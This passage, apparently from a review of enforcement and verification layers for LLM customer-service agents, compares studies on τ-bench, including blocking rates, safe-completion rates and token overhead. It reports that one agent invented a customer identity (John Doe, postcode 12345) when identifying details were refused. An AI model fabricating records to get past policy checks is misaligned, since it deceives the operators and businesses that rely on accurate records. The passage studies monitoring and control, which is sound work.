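Another objection is that blocking stops agents from doing useful work. The very low rates of safe completion in the review by Dantas and colleagues come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which also used τ-bench. The 94% interception rate came from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the agent completed only 0.6% of tasks safely. Across the paper's settings, verification multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

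Blocking did not reduce the share of retail tasks the agent completed, but it also failed to make those successes safe. Without a verifier, the agent completed 21.2% of the tasks, none of them safely. With the verifier, it completed 21.5%.

Other differences between this study and the test of Agent-C help explain the gap in safe completion. This study's verifier was a language model, and the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs. More importantly, Sah and colleagues counted invented identifiers as violations and found them in 93.7% of this model's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent entered the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, which the tool accepted. Agent-C's published rule does not check where an email address came from, so some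 of its compliant runs might have failed this stricter test.

Defenders of enforcement can reply that rules set a fixed minimum standard that people can inspect. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker Gemini model, the share of forbidden goals blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Enforcement did not prevent the weaker model from completing fewer permitted goals (68% instead of 90%). An auditor can also read the rules and replay a disputed run with the same verdict each time, whereas a language-model judge's verdict can vary.

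Operators can tighten the rules as they discover new failures. To stop an agent from inventing identities, Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result. Applied literally, this rule would also reject an email address that a customer had just typed, so it would have to accept identifiers from the customer's messages too, and the trace would have to include those messages.
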